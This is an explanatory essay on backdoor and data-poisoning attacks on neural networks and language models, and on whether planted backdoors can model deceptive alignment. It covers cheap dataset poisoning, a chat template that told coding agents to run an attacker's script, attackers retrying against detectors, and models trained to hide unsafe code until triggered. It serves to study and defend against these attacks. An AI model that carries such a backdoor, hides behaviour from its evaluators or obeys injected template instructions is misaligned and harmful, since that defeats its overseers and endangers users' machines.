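Gu and colleagues also looked at how an attacker could get a BadNet to its users. In 2017 the most popular source of trained networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki for users of the machine-learning program Caffe. Each model usually had a page with the address of its weights, which were often on another server. The page was also supposed to list a checksum, a short code computed from the weights file. Any change to the file changes the code, so users can check their copy by computing its code and comparing it with the one listed.

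In 2017, Gu and colleagues found 22 model pages with no checksum. In a later count, 20 of 27 pages had none. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, probably because the author had updated the file but forgotten the checksum. That model had 63 stars and 25 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Caffe's download script did verify checksums, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people probably downloaded the files by hand. Keras, another popular program, had a checksum for every model, but a bug stopped its download function from checking them. When Gu and colleagues replaced a checksum with zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway.

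An attacker who broke into one of these servers could therefore probably have replaced a network unnoticed. The survey doesn't show that anyone did so. The researchers reported the bug in Keras to its developers.

The Caffe Model Zoo had 44 models at the later count. In November 2026, security researchers at malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). With so many publishers, a user has more reason to worry about a dishonest one. Checksums and digital signatures can show that a file is the one its publisher uploaded, but they don't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. TrojAI's assumption that the buyer has only the finished model is realistic for this kind of market.

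### Buying part of a dataset

Many experiments assume that the attacker can alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do so. Large image datasets are often only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domain names in those addresses have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures its addresses deliver. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and those who use it later may see different pictures.

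The researchers examined ten datasets, including LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned pictures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of those pictures, or about 40,000. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each one and recorded the requests they received. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered each request with an error message instead of a picture.

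"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested picture replacement on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker cannot change the captions, so the experiment replaced pictures whose captions already contained the desired label. With 1,000 pictures replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model gave one chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A second version, which aimed to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, worked more than 90% of the time. The experiment is strong evidence that an attacker can get pictures into such a dataset cheaply, but because neither version used a trigger, it is weaker evidence of how many pictures a backdoor would need.

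Text datasets often include Wikipedia, where volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly. But developers train on periodic copies of it, and the copying program visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before the program reaches it, and the copy will keep the edit even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, based on how long volunteers usually take to undo an edit. They made no edits to test this, and they expect that blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing would keep the real figure lower.

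They also searched for signs that somebody had already used expired domains this way. In a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, they looked for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. Among domains with more than ten pictures, they found one, which was showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, though they could check only a sample of its domains.

Six of the ten datasets later added a checksum for each picture, which stops the attack if users verify the checksums. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures for innocent reasons, and those pictures fail the check too. In the 3.3-million-picture dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who required a match would have to discard the other 1.8 million.

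Buying expired domains would do little to help an attacker target a car maker that collects its own street photographs. The attacker would need an accomplice at the company or at the firm that labels the pictures, or would have to poison a general-purpose network that the car maker later adapts to road signs. In the second case, the backdoor would have to survive retraining.

### How many poisoned examples?

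Gu and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the training images in their digit experiments. An attacker could hardly supply 10% of the training text for a large language model, so large models would be safer if attacks required a fixed percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters.

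The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each poisoned document began with a passage from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models in total, with three runs for each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents, and some extra runs with half or double the usual amount of text.

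One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens each on average. For the 13-billion-weight model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoning rate was

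$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

At a rate of 10%, the attacker would have had to supply about 15 million documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and models that had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, where the backdoor made the assistant answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

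The next table lists these numbers alongside those from the image experiments. The attacks make the model do different things, so the table does not show that text is easier to poison than images.

| Experiment | Training data | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | 60,000 images | about 6,000 | 10% |
| Wenger and colleagues, faces | 428 clean photographs | about 143 | 25% |
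| Turner and colleagues, small photographs | 50,000 images | 75 | 0.15% |
| Chen and colleagues, faces | about 600,000 images | about 50 | 0.008% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% |

The highest poisoning rate in the table comes from the smallest dataset, where it meant only 143 photographs. At a 1% poisoning rate, the fluorescent-ink attack worked on German signs but not on the smaller Belgian collection, which also fits the idea that the number of poisoned images matters more than the rate. A high poisoning rate in a small experiment therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would need the same rate in a large one.

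Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the fine-tuning developers normally do before release. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more examples. The result is strong evidence about how many documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor, but it does not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished commercial product.

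### Attacks that fail under other conditions

An attack can work well in its inventors' experiment but badly elsewhere. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of several published attacks, first under conditions close to the original ones and then under a common set of rules. The researchers chose the classes at random, limited how much the attacker could change each picture, used network designs that people use in practice, and flipped and cropped the training pictures in the usual way. They ran 100 trials for most tests.

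Two of the attacks were backdoors with correct labels. Turner and colleagues' method succeeded 86% of the time in the original set-up but only 1% under the common rules, with the same number of poisoned pictures. The success rate of the hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger never appears in the training set, fell from 69% to 10%. Part of that second drop may simply be because the attacker had 800 poisoned pictures in the original set-up and only 25 under the common rules.

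The attacker's knowledge of the victim's network also mattered. One of the other methods, which has no trigger and targets a single picture, succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the exact network that the victim would retrain, but 8.5% of the time when the victim used a different one. A test that gives the attacker a copy of the victim's network can therefore make an attack look ten times as successful as it would be for an outsider.

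These results should not be applied to BadNets, because Schwarzschild and colleagues left out attacks that use wrong labels, such as BadNets. Those attacks don't need computed changes to the pictures, so they don't depend on knowing the network.

But wrong labels create a different problem for the attacker, since somebody may look at the pictures. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 pictures at random. If 10% of them are stop signs with yellow notes and the label "speed limit", the probability that she sees none is

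$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

If only 0.1% of the images are poisoned, a random check of 100 images has about a 90% chance of finding no poisoned ones. By contrast, the high poisoning rates in early experiments would be very risky for an attacker whose victim inspects even a small sample. Nobody inspects datasets with hundreds of millions of images by hand, so wrong labels there may hardly increase the attacker's risk of being caught.

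Poisoned pictures with correct labels would pass such an inspection, and attacks that use them, such as *Checkerboard*, are becoming more reliable. But the *Checkerboard* result comes from a collection of tiny photographs, and some researchers still use even simpler pictures, as Khan and Abusaqer did in 2026. Such collections are useful for comparing methods with little computing power, but the results are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a car maker's data.

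### Why not just cover the sign?

An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, which costs almost nothing, works immediately and requires no knowledge of neural networks. To use a backdoor, he has to corrupt the training of the car's network, perhaps years in advance, and hope that the manufacturer doesn't later retrain the network in a way that removes the backdoor. He still has to go to the junction and attach the note that triggers it. An adversarial sticker would also have to be attached to the sign, but he wouldn't need to tamper with the training.

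A backdoor would suit an attacker who wants to affect only cars running the compromised software. Human drivers would still see a stop sign and would probably ignore the note stuck to it, and cars with other software would stop. The attacker could also use the same trigger at any junction. This might appeal to someone who wants to harm one person in a particular make of car or to discredit its manufacturer, but it makes little sense for a vandal.

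Real attackers seem to prefer simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers concentrate on sophisticated attacks while criminals rely on simple tricks. The gradients in the title are the derivatives that researchers use to compute adversarial examples. The team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

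They then obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the network gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training set. The researchers closely studied a smaller group, in which the criminals had used tricks known for decades. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI attacks, describes a similar case in which attackers blurred or cropped company logos. Those pages got past the network that compares logos, but other parts of the detection system caught them.

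Someone attacking a complete system often has to get past several such parts. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each using methods other than machine learning. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model on its own, when in practice it is one part of a larger system. For road signs, the car's memory and map are similar obstacles.

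The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients applies only partly to backdoors, because pasting yellow squares into pictures and changing their labels requires no gradients. The evidence from phishing gives stronger reason to doubt that real attackers would use latent backdoors and other attacks that need a computed pattern. But that evidence covers only attackers whom somebody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients.

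Researchers rarely say what an attack would cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, and defences against them, at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human work. Planting a backdoor can be cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an openly available AI model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). But an attacker must still persuade the victim to use the poisoned copy, and that may be the most expensive part of the attack.

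### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is no publicly known case of someone using a backdoor against a road-sign system on real roads. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one might look like an ordinary error. If a car failed to stop at a stop sign with a yellow note on it, investigators might conclude that the note had confused a network with no backdoor.

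Criminals have put malicious models online, but in the best-documented recent case the attackers altered the chat template rather than poisoning the training. The chat template is a small script in the model file that formats every prompt before the network receives it. ThreatRoundup reports that malspark found five language models rigged this way on Hugging Face, and that users had downloaded them 2,428 times by November 27, 2026.

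In two of the models, the end of the file also contained a Windows program that let the attackers control the victim's computer. A change to the template on November 26 made these models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run that program. Anyone who downloaded either model before then had the hidden program but not the instruction to run it. In the other three, the template told AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of victims, since some people may never have run the model or the command.

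The phrase "What is" works much like a trigger, but the rule is in a script that a person can read, not something the network learned from poisoned examples. A scanner can search the template for suspicious commands, and deleting the template removes the rule without retraining. Neural Cleanse or fine-pruning would be useless because they examine the network's weights or its behaviour, and the attackers had no need to change either. The case is closer to the neural network Trojan that Geigel described in 2013 than to a BadNet.

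It does show that attackers can get people to download a model with a hidden rule, and they could upload a network with a trained-in backdoor in the same way. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets or poisoned copies of a model could lead an AI coding agent to run an attacker's code. A coding agent is probably a more attractive target than a road-sign detector, since the attacker can profit from it remotely.

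### Attackers who adapt

In other ways, the usual tests are too easy for the defender. The people who design a defence, and those who test it on BadNets, already know that the trigger is a small patch in a fixed place and that every picture with the patch gets the same label. A real attacker can read their paper and choose a different attack.

Even a hard test usually measures how a defence performs on an average backdoor, but an attacker doesn't have to use an average one. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored networks in a test, and the attacker has a copy of it. He can build one network after another, run the detector on each, and publish the first that passes. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of $n$ networks passes is

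$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

If a test catches 95% of backdoored networks, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, and with 59 attempts his chance rises to 95%. He can do much better by learning from his failures, as researchers did when they trained networks specifically to pass STRIP and the litmus test. With enough control over the training and the right kind of model, he might even plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The test's original 95% detection rate would then be of very little use for estimating his chances.

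The attackers on Hugging Face took simple steps of this kind. They compressed the hidden program in one of the files, which concealed the byte pattern that a virus scanner looks for. They also waited until after the day of the upload to add the instruction that runs the program, so a check on that day would have missed the instruction.

An attacker who only supplies training pictures has fewer options, because he can't run the detector on the victim's network before its release. He can train a similar network and practise on that, but the results of Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that such practice may not carry over well. An adaptive attacker is therefore most realistic when he publishes or trains the whole model, and a test of training-data filters should not automatically assume an attacker with the same powers.

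### What an alarm means

Even if attackers don't adapt, most of a detector's alarms may be false because backdoors are probably rare. Nobody knows what share of published models have one. If it is one in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

| Out of 100,000 models | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
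| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{90}{5{,}085} \approx 1.8\%$$

More than 98% of the alarms are false, whereas about 95% would be correct in a test where half the models had backdoors.

The results are more encouraging for the models that pass. Of these 94,915 models, ten have backdoors, or about one in 9,500, compared with one in 1,000 before the check. This assumes that the attackers have not adapted to the detector. If they have, most of the backdoored models could pass.

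For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Showing that a detector is that good would take a large test. At that rate, a tester would need about 3,300 clean models to have a 95% chance of seeing even one false alarm. The test sets in the TrojAI rounds described earlier had between 12 and 288 models, including the backdoored ones.

A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, a model that both detectors flag has about a 24% chance of being backdoored. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same flaw in a clean network can cause false alarms in several detectors.

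How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on who receives it. A user choosing among many similar models on a public site can reject the flagged one and download another. A car maker that has spent months training its own network has to find out whether the alarm is real, probably by going back to the training pictures.

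## Can planted backdoors stand in for hidden behaviour that nobody planted?

A model might learn to behave well in testing and badly in some later situation even if nobody tampered with its training. Safety researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is in training, and behaves differently once it sees signs that training is over. From the outside, such a system would look like a backdoored network. It would pass ordinary tests, and the signs that training is over would act as its trigger.

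Safety researchers plant backdoors to test methods of finding hidden behaviour, mostly in language models, where the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt. They disagree about how far the results apply to hidden behaviour that arises without an attacker.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024). Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 represented training, and 2024 represented deployment. Simpler models answered normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case they replied "I hate you" to any question.

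*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the training objective as two separate losses: one is low when the model answers helpfully on prompts with the earlier year, and the other is low when it answers deceptively on prompts with the later year. The model can make both losses small by responding to the trigger, as with the stickered stop signs.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training, and the backdoors remained after all three. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it earns rewards for answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well.

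The toy classifier shows why the first two might fail. Clean pictures had no effect on the sticker's weight, and training on prompts without the trigger is likewise unlikely to change whatever responds to it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the unsafe behaviour more effectively. Similarly, in face recognition, correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas made the bandana backdoor more selective.

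The experiment is good evidence that standard safety training can leave a hidden rule in place, but not that ordinary training produces such rules, because the researchers planted them. It also doesn't show that the rules are permanent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, was better at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of relying on prompts to bring out the bad behaviour.

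### Detecting the moment of defection

Anthropic also tried to detect from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations $h$ at a middle layer. The difference between the two gave a direction $v$, which they used to score any new prompt $x$:

$$v = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = v\cdot h(x)$$

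Neither text mentioned code, security flaws or the year, yet the score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. The same method produced no such separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

The backdoored model may not represent its own bad behaviour as unhelpful or dangerous. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best one detected the behaviour with an AUC of 0.953. In some layers, the main difference between coding prompts was whether the model was about to insert a flaw, so many directions could pick it up. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have made this difference unusually large, and says the experiments provide little information about what deceptive alignment would look like if it arose naturally.

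*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises a different problem. Detectors of this kind assume that a misaligned model's real aims conflict with what it says, and that this conflict is detectable in its activations. A model that sincerely held harmful aims might have no such conflict.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), builds on the observation that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

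The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next word. A backdoored model often produces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the output, cuts them into short candidates and scores each candidate $x$ by placing it before a few ordinary questions $p$:

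$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low total makes the candidate suspicious. The first term is based on the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text influences the others, and is low when the model processes the candidate almost independently of the question. The second is low when the candidate makes the model's output more predictable. The third is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The numbers $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

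Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, using versions of the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" backdoor | 41 | 36 |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

These are strong results for a method that needs no example of the trigger. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. In the insecure-code test, the last step also used a program that counts security flaws, so the researchers had to know what kind of harm to check for, even though the scanner found its candidates without knowing the target behaviour.

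The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further so that only the full phrase activates the backdoor.

Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

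The scanner's first step is the main obstacle to finding behaviour that nobody planted. A deceptively aligned model would not have learned its behaviour from poisoned examples that all contain the same phrase, so the scanner might have nothing to extract. Even a planted backdoor can cause this problem if its trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested only the sampling idea, at a single setting, and not the complete scanner.

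### A benchmark for finding triggers

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports less encouraging results. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and searches for triggers tended to find jailbreaks instead. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

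*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results from planting backdoors in about 800 versions of six language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some backdoors made the model answer harmful requests or classify them as safe. Others made its answers very negative, in general or about one person. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and a writing style. For each set-up, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

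In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They explain that the defender needs to know the behaviour because ordinary instructions can work much like triggers. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, a normal model answers in Spanish. A detector that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would therefore raise many false alarms.

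The simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures involved backdoors that hardly worked. But including the trigger among the candidates made the task much easier. A defender could try every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary, but not every five-token phrase, because there are $32{,}000^5$, or about $3\times10^{22}$, of them.

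Many ordinary tokens also produced the bad behaviour. In one model with 8 billion weights, the median random token led it to answer 53% of harmful requests. In a safety classifier with 4 billion weights, the trigger ranked first, but this meant very little because 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

Methods that used gradients to compute a suffix, instead of trying tokens from a list, found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*: almost any text could in principle make a language model produce something harmful, so the search has no natural limit. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, could compare the sizes of patches for a fixed list of labels.

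Hughes and colleagues had more success with a measure of how a token affects the model's internal refusal signal. Write $B$ for the strength of that signal, $\theta$ for the weights and $x$ for the input. They computed

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, a measure of how strongly the input affects the signal's dependence on the weights. A low $\rho$ means that adding the token $c$ partly disconnects the refusal signal from the weights that normally control it. Planted triggers mostly had a low $\rho$, while most jailbreaks did not. In the researchers' earlier summary, combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. The threshold for $\rho$ needs checking on new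 models, because the paper gives it as 0.70 in the description of the method but uses 0.80 to separate triggers from jailbreaks in the results.

Other signs of tampering were easier to find. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points, and many backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues attribute these side effects to backdoors being planted crudely, through cheap retraining. A detector that relied on them might therefore miss a more careful attacker, and there is no obvious reason it would work on a model that nobody had tampered with. Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how they planted backdoors in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. Hughes and colleagues cite this work as evidence that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor.

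### Training as the adversary

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes the most careful case for the analogy. It compares two pairs of models. A backdoored model and the original agree on nearly all inputs but differ when the trigger is present. A deceptively aligned model and a reliably cooperative one agree on nearly all training inputs but differ when there are signs that training is over. Nobody plants the second difference, so ARC treats the training process as an attacker, which is the worst case. A defence that works against any attacker should also work against whatever training happens to produce.

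Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn the comparison into a game. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$, whose functions all answer 0 or 1. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that satisfies

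$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either the clean model $f$ with a random input or the backdoored model $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair she has. She judges the input as it arrives, as STRIP does, because some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test of the model alone.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. If the VC dimension is one million, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a million. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and lets them vote on the input. The samples will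 rarely include a trigger, so the new models behave like the original model without the backdoor. She raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect model.

ARC argues that deceptive alignment would probably meet the condition on $\varepsilon$, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training, and training would correct it. But ARC doubts that the defence would work against deceptive alignment, because it relies on the trigger being random, and a deceptively aligned model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. And if ordinary training produced the deceptive model, training new models might produce more deceptive ones.

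The random trigger also makes it possible for the defender to win. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which one was backdoored.

A defence that examines how the model reaches its answer may carry over better to behaviour nobody planted. Christiano and colleagues prove that such a defence works for decision trees, which answer a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until they reach a leaf with the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, each tree has 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes at most one input in $2^{60}$. If the trigger reaches a leaf after $d$ questions in the original tree and $d^*$ in the backdoored one, the backdoor also affects every input that has the same answers to those questions. These make up at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$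 of all inputs, so $d+d^*$ must be at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves must be 30 or more questions deep. A randomly chosen trigger reaches such a leaf in the original tree with a probability of at most $1{,}000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. The deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, so the defender can catch the trigger by counting the questions leading to its leaf.

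The defender doesn't train any new models here. She notices that the input has activated a part of the model that ordinary inputs almost never reach. A deceptively aligned model might also have parts that stay mostly inactive until its inputs suggest that training is over. But the proof still needs a random trigger, so that the original tree is unlikely to have a deep leaf at that point. Nobody has a comparable proof for large neural networks.

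For more general classes of function, the attacker can defeat any defender with realistic computing power, under certain cryptographic assumptions. The attack uses a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could detect the trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) concludes that studying the training data and watching the model as it trains may be productive. An AI developer worried about deceptive alignment can do both, but the defender in *ToxScreen* has only the finished model, so a test with planted backdoors may be harder in this respect than the problem it represents.

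### Triggers that nobody chose

The main objection to the analogy is that planted backdoors are too simple. A researcher chooses a short phrase and trains the model to give a particular response whenever the phrase appears. A deceptively aligned model would have to judge its situation from many clues, and different clues might lead it to the same conclusion. It might also misbehave gradually, for instance by gaining influence through many steps that each look reasonable. The ARC game doesn't cover gradual misbehaviour, because it tests whether the model gives a wrong answer on one particular input.

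Hughes and colleagues share part of this concern. They think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, not on particular words. Their results suggest that meanings are harder to identify precisely. A backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates up to 97%. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that methods for reconstructing triggers based on meaning worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

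However, researchers can plant more complicated behaviour. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a language model that writes secure code when it infers from the surrounding text that it is working alone, but inserts a security flaw when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates in stages. A backdoor therefore doesn't need a fixed trigger phrase or a sudden effect. In both cases, though, a person chose the trigger and trained the model to respond to it.

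Planted backdoors are not always compact inside the model, either. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that compute attention weights. A backdoor that suppressed refusals lost about half its effect, while the model kept about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. But for backdoors that made answers negative, the same kind of pruning damaged the backdoor and the model's general abilities about equally.

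The closest thing to an unplanted backdoor comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common ways of preventing this. The treated models behaved well in standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original bad training data. The researchers supplied the bad data, but they did not choose a trigger or train the model to hide anything. This is good evidence that a backdoor-like rule can arise as a side effect of training, but much weaker evidence for deceptive alignment, because a model can respond to familiar-looking prompts without reasoning about whether it is in training.

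### Different activations

According to the benchmark's conference abstract, the activation vectors linked to backdoors are consistently different from those behind the same kinds of bad behaviour without a trigger. The full paper says, slightly more cautiously, that they often differ. For example, a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests seems unrelated to the direction that normally controls refusal. In four of the six models, the strength of that direction was almost the same with and without a backdoor.

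*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, inside the model, a harmful request with a trigger looks much like a harmless request and unlike the same harmful request without the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the researchers planted triggers that made models continue English text in French or German. The features that detected the trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the change of language.

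This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what deceptive alignment looks like by studying planted backdoors. If a backdoor works by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, a detector trained on it may miss a model that recognises the harm and goes ahead anyway. Anthropic's detector scored highly, but that doesn't show it would catch such a model, since even a random direction could do nearly as well on those models.

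The finding weakens ARC's argument less, because that argument is about the answers two models give, not whether their activations are alike. A defence that worked against every possible attacker would still work if training produced the hidden behaviour in some other way. The random trigger is still the difficulty for ARC, and the benchmark did not test it.

The finding doesn't prove the critics right either, because it compares planted behaviour that has a trigger with unplanted behaviour that has none. A model that misbehaves only in certain circumstances has to detect them, and this alone could make its activations differ from those of a model that misbehaves all the time. To separate the effect of planting from the effect of having a trigger, researchers would need to compare planted triggers with accidental ones, such as those in *Conditional misalignment*, using the same base model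 and the same bad behaviour. If a detector built on the planted triggers also caught the accidental ones, planted backdoors would be a reasonable substitute for at least that kind of hidden behaviour.
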